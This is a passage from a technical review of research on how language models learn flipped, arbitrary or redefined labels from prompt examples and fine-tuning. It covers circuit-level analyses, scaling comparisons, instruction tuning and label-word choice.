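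An instruction explaining that the labels were flipped helped at first, but stopped helping once the prompt contained enough examples. Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from pre-training have a lasting effect that examples cannot overcome. Their evidence is good for the models and prompt lengths they tried, but it is mainly about how certain the models were. A model can remain less sure of flipped labels indefinitely and still give the right answer. This is partly why Wei and colleagues, who measured accuracy, reached a more optimistic conclusion about large models.

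The position of an example matters too. In one test, one prompt switched from original to flipped labels halfway through, another switched from flipped to original, and a third alternated between them. By the end, all three prompts contained equal numbers of each, but the models' answers differed and leaned towards whichever pairing came last.

### How a label gets from the examples to the answer

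These experiments examine only the prompt and the answer, but other researchers have studied what happens inside the model. Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head compares a query, computed at the later token, with a key at each earlier token, and copies the values stored at the tokens whose keys match best. A head's attention across all the tokens adds up to one.

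Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, showed that the label words in a prompt's examples collect information from the text before them. When they blocked this flow in the first five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the models' answers changed considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking the flow to other words instead, had little effect. In the deeper layers, the attention from the final position to each label word predicted the answer fairly well.

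They then kept only the internal states at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:", and GPT-J gave its original answer 89% of the time. When they kept only the text of those words, it did so 53% of the time. The useful information was therefore what the model had stored at the label positions from the examples, rather than the label words themselves.

Wang and colleagues call these positions anchors, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* uses the term for a separate idea, the influence of a word's ordinary meaning on the model. Blocking the flow of information to the labels had similar effects when the labels were unrelated to the task, so the model can collect information at label words whether or not their meaning helps.

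Gao and Gao worked out what a label position stores and how the model uses it. They gave three models, each with three to four billion parameters, short sentences followed by labels such as "foo" and "bar". They mainly ran two prompts that differed in one respect, then copied part of the network's internal activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moved towards the first's, that part of the network carried the difference between the prompts. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, the model they examined most closely.

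**Writing the class at the label.** About twenty attention heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and write the sentence's class at the label's position. Each label position then holds a key, the class of the sentence, and a value, the identity of the label. After a compliment labelled "foo", the position holds "compliment" as its key and "foo" as its value. Replacing a sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label positions accounted for 2.35 of this. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the sentence affected the answer almost entirely through its class.

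**Matching and copying.** When the model reaches the new sentence, two heads produce much of the encoding of its class at the position where the answer will go. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this encoding with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Other heads and later parts of the network then turn the copied labels into a prediction. No single reader is essential, but removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers hardly changed it.

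Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied a label would usually be wrong. Sixteen attention heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice, and supply about half of the signal that switches on the readers, the heads that copy labels. Without that signal, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Qwen3-4B found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. An experiment that gives each arbitrary label only once could therefore badly underestimate what a model can learn.

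**Suppressing the latest label.** The reader heads favour recent examples, much as the models did in the tests by Kossen and colleagues. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppress the label that appeared last. They make the answer less dependent on the order of the examples, but also weaker on average. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

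Gao and Gao trained small networks from scratch to find out why a gate develops. In six runs where copying a matching label was always right, no gate appeared. They then changed the training data so that copying helped only when labels repeated, and a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. This suggests that the larger models have a gate because copying often gives wrong predictions in ordinary text.

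The circuit comes close to treating labels as arbitrary codes. It sorts sentences by class and copies whatever label is attached, so swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the answer. It resembles the time-series classifier that Yeh and colleagues designed to treat labels as interchangeable. Unlike that classifier, the circuit arose from ordinary pre-training.

The circuit can only use distinctions that the model already represents. Qwen3-4B never learned to sort words by their third letter or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many examples it received. When the experimenters inserted the missing class information by hand, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%. This partly supports the prediction by Min and colleagues that in-context learning depends on what the model learned in pre-training. The model can pick up an entirely new pairing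 of classes and labels from the prompt, but it probably has to represent the difference between the classes beforehand.

Wang and colleagues and Gao and Gao both found that labels collect information from the examples and that later layers read it from there. Wang and colleagues found that the first five layers were crucial for gathering this information, while according to Gao and Gao, the model writes the class in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and interventions, and blocking all information to a label in the early layers may disrupt more than the class.

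### What changes when the labels are real words

Gao and Gao next used four more natural distinctions: animals and food, English and Spanish, questions and statements, and good and bad experiences. Each prompt had twelve examples and came in several versions, with arbitrary labels, the ordinary words for the classes, or those words swapped. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin was about 1.6 nats with arbitrary labels, 5.4 with the ordinary words, and 0.35 with the words swapped. The correct label was therefore typically about 220 times as probable as the other one with the ordinary words, and 1.4 times as probable when they were swapped.

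Splitting these margins into R and P as before gives 2.87 nats for the examples and 2.52 for the words' meaning. The two parts were also similar in size in the other two models. This is why exchanging the labels nearly cancelled out the examples' effect without reversing the average answer.

The part that follows the examples used the same kinds of heads as before, but many more of them. When the experimenters kept only the heads they had found using arbitrary labels, R fell by 2.16 nats, most of its value. A search found 110 more heads that mattered for real words, and adding these brought R to within 0.16 nats of its original value. When the labels were arbitrary, the new heads attended to the same positions but had little effect on the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that many heads can copy a familiar word such as "animal" into the answer, but only a few can copy any token.

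The part that follows word meaning lies outside this circuit. Much of it seems to depend on the network's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately instead of moving information between positions. Removing most of these blocks caused a drop of 3.8 nats with real words and 1.1 with arbitrary labels. Removing the unidentified heads in the late layers strengthened the influence of word meaning by about 2 nats, so on balance those heads had been weakening it. The evidence roughly locates the influence of word meaning, but no experiment traced it from the label word to the answer, as other experiments did for the examples.

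Overall, the evidence suggests that these models use a label's meaning and treat it as an arbitrary code at the same time. The two processes happen in largely separate parts of the network, and their contributions combine in the answer.

Nearly all the evidence for this account comes from tasks that sort short texts into two classes, with one-token labels and at most twelve examples. The account does not cover following instructions, writing longer responses or keeping many classes apart, so it can't directly explain the results with 17 grammatical tags. Gao and Gao fitted a formula to the readers' attention at twelve examples, but it failed at eighteen. Each reader seemed to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, and adding examples only divided it further. That might help explain why learning from flipped labels levelled off in Kossen and colleagues' experiments,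 although they used different models and much longer prompts.

### The same circuit in smaller and larger models

Gao and Gao repeated the comparison in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All four had readers, brakes and a working gate. The table gives average margins in nats, with R and P calculated from the natural and flipped labels.

| Parameters | Arbitrary labels | Natural labels | Flipped labels | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | P/R |
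|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

Larger models followed flipped labels better. The influence of the words' meanings (P) more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest, but the influence of the examples (R) grew faster, so the examples increasingly outweighed the meanings. A model can therefore get better at following flipped labels without any new component, if the balance between existing influences changes.

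The heads that held back word meaning may contribute to this change. Their combined effect rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, as the margin on flipped labels also rose. The strength of the gate showed no such trend. Four models from one family are not enough to establish that these heads cause the improvement, since R and the number of heads also differ between the models.

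Gao and Gao also tested a version of the four-billion-parameter model that had been further trained to follow instructions. R rose to 7.30 nats and P to 6.75, each about two and a half times its previous value. Both the examples and the words' meaning had much more influence, but the ratio of R to P barely changed, and the margin on flipped labels rose only from 0.35 to about 0.55 nats.

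## How the result changes with model size, instruction tuning and more examples

Gao and Gao compared four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the influence of the examples grew faster with model size than the influence of the labels' meanings. Wei and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion parameters and found that some of the largest reversed most of their answers when the labels in the examples were flipped.

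### Flipped labels in five families of models

The five families were GPT-3 (about 350 million to 175 billion parameters), InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion) and Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with instruction tuning (fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions). OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed their order by size. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three models had the same training data and differed only in size.

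Each prompt contained sixteen examples per class from one of six two-class tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. The experimenters flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and scored the model's answers against the original labels. Flipping half of the labels makes them random, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50% when more than half are flipped.

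The accuracy of small models changed little, and many stayed at or above chance even when every label was flipped. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels on most test items. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

The accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance when the labels were flipped, so Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model, although it had more than twice as many parameters as the middle-sized PaLM. This makes the claim about size partly circular. On two of the tasks, GPT-3 was at chance even with correct labels, so there was no accuracy to reverse. Training must matter as well as size. The task also matters, because even small models moved towards the flipped labels when judging whether a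 sentence was subjective or objective. Wei and colleagues could not explain why.

### Stronger priors that are easier to override

Whether a model follows flipped labels depends on the difference between two influences, F = R − P, where R comes from the examples and P from the words' ordinary meaning. P is presumably larger in larger models because they associate "negative" more strongly with the text it normally describes, which should make flipped labels harder for them to follow. They can still follow the flipped labels if R is larger than P.

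Suppose a small model has a P of 2 nats and each flipped example adds 0.05 nats to R. After 32 examples, R is 1.6 and F is −0.4, so the model gives the ordinary answer. Now suppose a large model has a P of 4 nats and each example adds 0.2 nats to R, four times as much as in the small model. After 32 examples, R is 6.4 and F is 2.4, so the large model gives the flipped answer even though its prior is twice as strong.

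With these made-up numbers, the small model would also switch after 40 examples if every example added the same amount. But Kossen and colleagues found in their experiments that learning from flipped labels levelled off, so a small model might never switch, however long the prompt.

### Learning labels that mean nothing

When Wei and colleagues replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance with eight examples per class, while the largest was well above it. The two smaller Codex models were also near chance on this task, while the largest passed 80%. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models could learn the new labels.

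Medium-sized models had the most trouble when the examples contradicted the labels' usual meanings. On film reviews, text-curie-001 scored up to 74 points higher with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones, when its answers were scored against the labeling used in the prompt. It could learn from the examples what an arbitrary label stood for, but not that familiar labels had been swapped.

The larger models also seemed to learn the class itself rather than the surface style of the examples. When the experimenters took the examples and test items from different collections of film reviews instead of the same one, the smallest InstructGPT model's score fell from 80% to 54%, while the larger text-davinci-001 stayed at 93%. But even the largest models still needed meaningful inputs. They were at chance on almost every task when the experimenters replaced every input word with another word from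 the prompt.

A further test used only numbers. For each prompt, a program chose sixteen random coefficients and a threshold. The model saw 32 labeled lists of numbers, half with a weighted sum above the threshold and half with a sum at or below it, and had to classify a new list without being told the coefficients. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

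With 100 test items, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. However, the largest Codex model did beat chance with lists of 64 numbers. PaLM showed no clear effect of size, since all three models could handle lists of eight, the longest that fitted in their prompts. Wei and colleagues accept that size alone does not explain the Codex result.

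Pan and colleagues found that task learning improves with model size, while task recognition does not. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that hinted at the task. They also randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every test item, so that a slight association, such as "0" with "negative", would cancel out.

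Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples. Small models mostly did better with meaningful labels assigned at random than with meaningless labels assigned correctly. The largest models, given 32 examples, did better with the meaningless labels assigned correctly. With meaningless labels, accuracy rose less steeply with model size on tasks like RTE than on sentiment, perhaps because models rely more on prior knowledge when a task is hard.

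The two studies got different results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pan and colleagues found that with sixteen examples it did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, it often lost more accuracy than smaller models in the same family when "foo" and "bar" replaced the real labels. The tasks, prompts and replacement labels all differed, so neither study establishes the size at which models become able to learn arbitrary labels.

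Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger. Two models of the same size could therefore weigh labels and examples differently, depending on how they were pre-trained.

### What instruction tuning changes

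Wei and colleagues compared each PaLM model with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Tuning improved accuracy with arbitrary labels. Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B on average, almost as high as PaLM-62B. But tuning made the models worse at following flipped labels. A model that follows them should score below chance, and no Flan-PaLM model did, even when every label was flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the learning of new pairings and the use of semantic priors (what the labels already mean), but has a larger effect on the use of priors.

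One possible reason is that Flan-PaLM's tuning tasks used ordinary labels. The examples and the meanings of the labels always pointed to the same answer, so the model never had to choose between them. Tuning on arbitrary labels instead restores some of the lost ability to follow flipped labels, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023).

It is less certain how far this extends beyond PaLM. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions, yet it reversed its answers more fully than any PaLM model. Wei and colleagues did not compare the InstructGPT family with GPT-3 because they could not tell what else had changed between the two. Gao and Gao found that instruction tuning raised both influences by about the same factor in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. There were also large exceptions to the average effect within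 PaLM. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective using arbitrary labels, the untuned PaLM-8B beat its tuned version by 23 points.

### What more examples change

Wei and colleagues found that, at least with arbitrary labels, large models gained more than small ones from each increase in the number of examples. Their prompts held at most 32 examples per class, while Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites Agarwal's results as evidence that long prompts can overcome a model's biases. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites the same results as evidence that smaller models still struggle to override label meanings. Both descriptions could be right, since a model that learns little from each example needs many more of them and may stop learning before it has seen enough.

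### A theory based on features and noise

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation. They study two simplified networks for which they can work out the best possible solution at each size.

The first network learns linear regression from examples. Each input is a list of numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them, with new weights for every task. The network has a single attention layer. Its size is measured by its rank r, the number of independent input directions it can use. The best network of rank r uses only the r directions in which the inputs vary most. Shi and colleagues compare these directions to informative words such as "positive", and the unused ones to words such as "even" or "just".

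After long pre-training prompts, the network's expected error on a new task is approximately

error ≈ U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M

S is the strength of the part of the task that depends on directions the network uses, and U is the strength of the part that depends on directions it doesn't use. M is the number of examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the random noise in their labels. As the network uses more directions (larger r), U shrinks because less of the task depends on unused directions, but the terms multiplied by r grow because each extra direction adds noise.

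If a small network already covers everything the task needs, U is zero and a larger network can only do worse. Its extra error is

(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

where r′ is the larger rank. With ranks of 4 and 12, sixteen examples, and S and σ² both equal to 1, the extra error is 8 × 2 / 16 = 1. Without label noise it would be 0.5. With 160 noisy examples it would be 0.1, so longer prompts make the disadvantage much smaller.

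In the second setting, every input has hidden features, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. In most pre-training tasks, those two come from a small set of important features. Model size here means the number of attention heads. The best small network handles only the important features, while the best large network handles every feature and contains all the parts of the small one. When two out of eight features are important, the small network takes in half as much noise as the large one, measured by the expected square of the noise.

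Shi and colleagues then flipped labels for Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, using sixteen examples and five two-class tasks. Larger models were more accurate with correct labels, but their accuracy fell more as the share of flipped labels rose. In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both, as the theory predicts.

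The theory fits prompts with some wrong labels better than prompts with every label flipped, because labels that are all flipped follow a consistent rule and contain no random noise. The regression network's prediction is a weighted sum of the example labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at any rank. In the parity network, the heads come in matched pairs that cancel the reversal, so its prediction stays the same at either size. Neither network has a prior about which label goes with which class, so they don't reproduce the main finding that small models keep to the words' meanings while large ones switch to the flipped labels.

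Wei and colleagues present following flipped labels as an ability, whereas Shi and colleagues' theory explains the same behaviour as a lack of robustness. The better description depends on whether the user flipped the labels on purpose.

### Can small models follow flipped labels?

*Semantic Anchors* concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meanings of label words from a few examples. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all seven models learned from flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The studies used different prompts and counted success differently.

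| Study | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 350 million to 540 billion | 32 | Accuracy against the original labels |
| *Semantic Anchors* | 1 to 12 billion | 1 to 8 | Share of answers that match the flipped labels, among other measures |
| *Beyond Transformers* | About 1 to 1.5 billion | 4 to 32 | Gain against the flipped labels, compared with no examples |

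With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 90.4% accurate on film reviews, so only 9.6% of its answers would have matched the flipped labels. After eight flipped examples, 52.6% did. *Beyond Transformers* would count this 43-point gain as substantial learning, but 52.6% is only 2.6 points above chance, so the same result could also be read as almost no learning.

A model can also improve and still score below chance. If its accuracy on the flipped labels rises from 20% to 45%, it has learned something from the examples but still answers by the words' usual meaning more than half the time. The gains in *Beyond Transformers* therefore do not show that very small models reliably reverse their answers.

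*Semantic Anchors* has the opposite weakness, because it stopped at eight examples. On sentiment tasks, accuracy against the original labels fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, with no sign of levelling off. Its case is stronger for tasks with more than two classes. On news topics, the examples disrupted the old pairing more than they taught the new one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the original label 43.9% of the time, the new label 20.8% of the time, and neither in over a third of its answers.

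The difficulty with swapped labels seems to come partly from prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a task in which the model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples in the prompt worked badly on their own, and fine-tuning worked much better.

### When the prompt redefines a symbol

A prompt can also change a word's meaning by stating a new one. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, included a task like this called Redefine. One prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, with a choice between 4 and 3. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) found in *Inverse Scaling* that the largest model did worse than the smallest in every model series they tested. All the smallest models scored above chance, but more than half of the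 largest did not. They explain this by saying that larger models rely more on what they learned in pre-training and less on the prompt. This explanation seems to contradict the flipped-label results.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the task to PaLM, with the following accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
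|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| With one worked example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| With one example that includes reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

On six of the contest's eleven tasks, but not on Redefine, PaLM's accuracy fell with size and then recovered in the largest model. One worked example raised the largest model's accuracy on Redefine by 25 points and removed the downward trend. The example showed the model what kind of answer the task required, which the redefinition alone apparently had not done. When the example included written-out reasoning, the largest model was the most accurate of the four, though the trend became positive partly because the smallest model did so badly.

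Small models may have scored well without understanding the redefinition. Another Redefine prompt told the model to treat numbers as text and asked for the first digit of "998+109". The intended answer was 9, but a model that did the sum would get 1107 and answer 1. A model that cannot add is less likely to give that wrong answer. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for the contest as a whole: models must become good enough to do the familiar task before it can distract them from the intended one.

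*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a close parallel to flipped labels in computer code. Its Python prompts swap the names of two built-in functions, so that "len" prints and "print" measures length. Larger models were more likely to keep using the names in the usual, now incorrect, way. The prompts made the swap in a single line of code and gave no examples of the new usage, whereas the flipped-label prompts that large models followed contained dozens of examples.

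### Newer models

Tests of redefined words gave a different result for model size. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) tested eleven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with no strong associations, such as "class". Wang compared the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital" after each prompt. The margin for "forest" over "hospital" was the measure, and its drop from the control prompt to the "doctor" prompt shows how much the familiar meaning interferes.

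In one instruction-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters, the familiar meaning reduced the margin in favour of "forest" from 16.6 nats to 8.0. The model still strongly favoured "forest", so accuracy alone would have shown no effect. Average interference ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 nats across the eleven models. It was greater when the familiar association was stronger, and smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

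Both trends conflict with the older results, in which larger models did worse on Redefine and instruction tuning made PaLM more likely to keep using the usual meanings. Instruction tuning may help when the prompt states the new meaning and hurt when the model has to infer it from examples. Eleven models from four families are too few to settle this, and all were far smaller than the largest PaLM.

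A stated definition can also be easily overridden. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as another and then asked it to complete a sentence. For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and gave it a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But a single sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way, placed after the instruction, made the model prefer "mouse" again. Without the redefinition, the same kind of sentence had almost no effect.

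Liu's experiments suggest that even small recent models readily take their answers from the labels in the prompt. He gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight animal descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. Qwen3-8B was 86% accurate when the examples had balanced labels and 0% when they were all "cat". When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the four models he tested gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the labels in the prompt override meaning. The results support this for the choice of vocabulary, but eight examples with the same label are also good evidence that the label never changes. Neither prompt contained a consistent pairing that contradicted the words' meanings, so the results do not show that small models can learn flipped labels.

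Models still make errors when ordinary documents redefine familiar words. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) asked three models about such words in contracts, online communities and technical documentation. These words caused the most errors when the definition was missing. In real contracts, supplying the definition corrected only about half of the errors.

It is still unclear whether the trend that Wei and colleagues found continues in today's largest models, because the evidence on them is indirect. The largest models in the flipped-label comparisons are PaLM-540B and OpenAI models from the same period, and the tests on models from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve fewer than 15 billion parameters. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models with up to about 32 billion. Sixteen examples greatly improved the models'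 answers about images that contradicted what they had learned in training, but the answer words kept their ordinary meanings. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) includes frontier reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Many were much better than open models at using relations between tokens that they had to infer from the prompt, though none solved the task completely, and that task did not swap familiar labels either.

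## Fine-tuning models to predict renamed labels

Fine-tuning can teach a small model to use label words with their meanings reversed, sometimes from a few dozen examples, even if the model keeps to their usual meanings when prompted. The choice of label words still affects how quickly the model learns.

### Why words give a model a head start

A developer can turn a language model into a classifier by adding a new output layer, with one numbered output per class. Alternatively, the model can answer with words from its vocabulary, using the output layer it already has. Both versions score a label in the same way:

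score of label v = w_v · h

Here h is the list of numbers representing the text at the point where the answer goes, and w_v is a list of the same length for label v. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The margin for "great" over "terrible" is therefore (w_great − w_terrible) · h.

Pre-training has already set the lists of numbers for "great" and "terrible", so the margin of "great" over "terrible" tends to be positive after a good review. A new output layer starts with random numbers, so its margin at first has no useful connection to the review. In RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text, two new outputs add 2,048 numbers that training must set from scratch.

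The cleanest way to measure how much meaningful labels help is to keep the model fixed and change only the label words. Athiwaratkun, Krone and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Natural Language for Generative Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned the language model T5 to mark phrases in spoken commands, such as the artist's name in a request to play music. Trained on roughly one sentence per label type, the model reached an F1 score of 60.4 with plain English labels, 57.5 with the dataset's own labels and 50.1 with numbers.

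Training the model on another labelling task beforehand raised the score to 63.8 with English labels and 57.4 with numbers. The gap shrank from 10.3 points to 6.4, so part of the numbers' disadvantage probably came from the unfamiliar output format.

Condition labels can also make the target behavior more likely before any fine-tuning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an English label raised the log-probability of reckless answers by 4 to 14 nats at that stage, while a new token raised it by at most 1.6 nats in Qwen and not at all in Gemma.

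### Matching, unrelated and reversed words

In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on sixteen film-review sentences per class. They added "It was" and a blank to the end of each sentence, and the model filled the blank with one of two words. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across five training sets.

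| Word for good / bad reviews | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| New output layer | 81.4 | 3.8 |

Before training, the model was 83.6% accurate with "great" and "terrible", so it would have scored about 16% against the reversed labels. After fine-tuning on 32 reversed examples, it scored 83.2% against them. Fine-tuning therefore reversed most of its answers, whereas many small models stayed close to their original answers when given the same number of reversed examples in a prompt.

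Swapping "cat" and "dog" changes accuracy by about 5 points, which suggests that RoBERTa associates "cat" more with praise. The average of the two orders is 88.9%, about 4 points below "great" and "terrible" and 6 above "great" and "terrible" reversed. We would expect this ranking if the model uses the words' meaning.

Even badly assigned words gave higher accuracy than a new output layer. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 77.2% with "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in their natural roles, 60.6% with the three words swapped, and 48.4% with a new output layer. The model may already separate the classes in a way that these words can express, so that training mainly has to reassign the words. But the model with the new output layer also had no fill-in-the-blank text around the sentences, which could explain some of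 the difference.

### What more data changes

Fine-tuning corrects a wrong expectation more strongly than it reinforces a right one. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. With two labels, the gradient of this loss with respect to the margin (the log-odds of the correct label) has size 1 − p. If the margin initially favours the correct label by 2 nats, p is 0.88 and the gradient's size is 0.12. If it favours the wrong label by 2 nats, p is 0.12 and the gradient's size is 0.88, about seven times as large. A misleading label word therefore requires extra training at first, but with enough examples accuracy should depend mostly on how well the model can tell the classes apart.

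Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, tested this by training T5 to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. A query scores 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. The table gives the average over all queries.

| Word for relevant / irrelevant | 2,000 examples | 20,000 examples | All data |
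|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.238 | 0.261 | 0.355 |
| false / true | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.340 |
| hot / cold | 0.205 | 0.216 | 0.353 |
| apple / orange | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.358 |
| hot / orange | 0.202 | 0.212 | 0.351 |
| ab / de (word fragments) | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.348 |

With 20,000 examples, the best and worst labels were 0.110 apart, and the model trained with word fragments as labels ranked documents worse than the keyword search it was meant to improve, which scored 0.184. With all the data, about 500,000 queries paired with relevant documents, the gap between labels was 0.018. The reversed words then scored lowest, but on the smaller training sets, unlike in the film-review experiment, they scored higher than most of the unrelated words. These differences are uncertain, because many of the confidence intervals at 2,000 examples overlap and there are none for the full data.

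Other work also finds little difference when data are plentiful. *RankT5* (2022) reports nearly equal scores on the same ranking data whether the model used "true" or a meaningless placeholder token. *P-Tuning v2* (2021), which trains a small set of added parameters on full datasets, reports no significant difference between label words and new numbered outputs. On SNLI, Gao and colleagues found that their method, which used label words and put worked examples in the prompt, performed about the same as a new output layer once there were about 256 examples per class.

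Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measure how many training examples meaningful answer words are worth. For example, if a model reaches 80% accuracy after 100 examples with ordinary answer words and after 400 with random first names, the ordinary words are worth 300 examples at that accuracy. Le Scao and Rush average this difference over the range of accuracies both versions reach.

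On CB, a small dataset about whether a text supports a statement, using ordinary words as labels instead of names helped as much as adding 78 training examples. Using a prompt with ordinary words instead of a new output layer helped as much as adding 90, so the words accounted for most of the benefit. On MNLI, a similar task with about 393,000 examples, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples, but the words contributed only 150 of these, with an uncertainty of 252. On a task about word senses, names did better than ordinary words, so the benefit of meaningful labels depends on the task.

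### Instructions and answer words

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) varied the instruction and the answer words separately. Their main task was RTE, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. They wrote more than 30 instruction templates, including sensible questions, misleading ones such as "is this a sports news?", and an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. They fine-tuned models with 235 million to 11 billion parameters on up to 256 examples, and tested GPT-3 with examples in the prompt.

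Models trained to answer "yes" or "no" learned as quickly when the template contained an irrelevant remark as when it contained a sensible question. They usually did much worse when the template had no added text. Misleading questions slowed some models but not others.

The answer words mattered far more than the instructions. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, the smallest model, by 22.2 points when it was trained on 32 examples with a good instruction. T0, a three-billion-parameter model tuned on instructions, learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog".

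Webson and Pavlick conclude that the models do not use instructions as people do. The bonito result is only moderate evidence for this, because a person could also ignore an irrelevant remark and work out the task from the examples. Stronger evidence comes from a test without examples, in which T0++, a version tuned on more datasets, was asked whether the second statement was grammatically correct. It scored 78% on the original task, the same as with a proper instruction. A model that answered the grammar question correctly would have scored only 52.7%.

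The answer words affected learning in the direction their meaning predicts, but meaning was not the only influence. "Agree" and "disagree" fit the task well, yet models learned them much more slowly than "yes" and "no", and the gap between "yes"/"no" and similar pairs lasted until 256 examples. How familiar a word is as an answer probably matters too.

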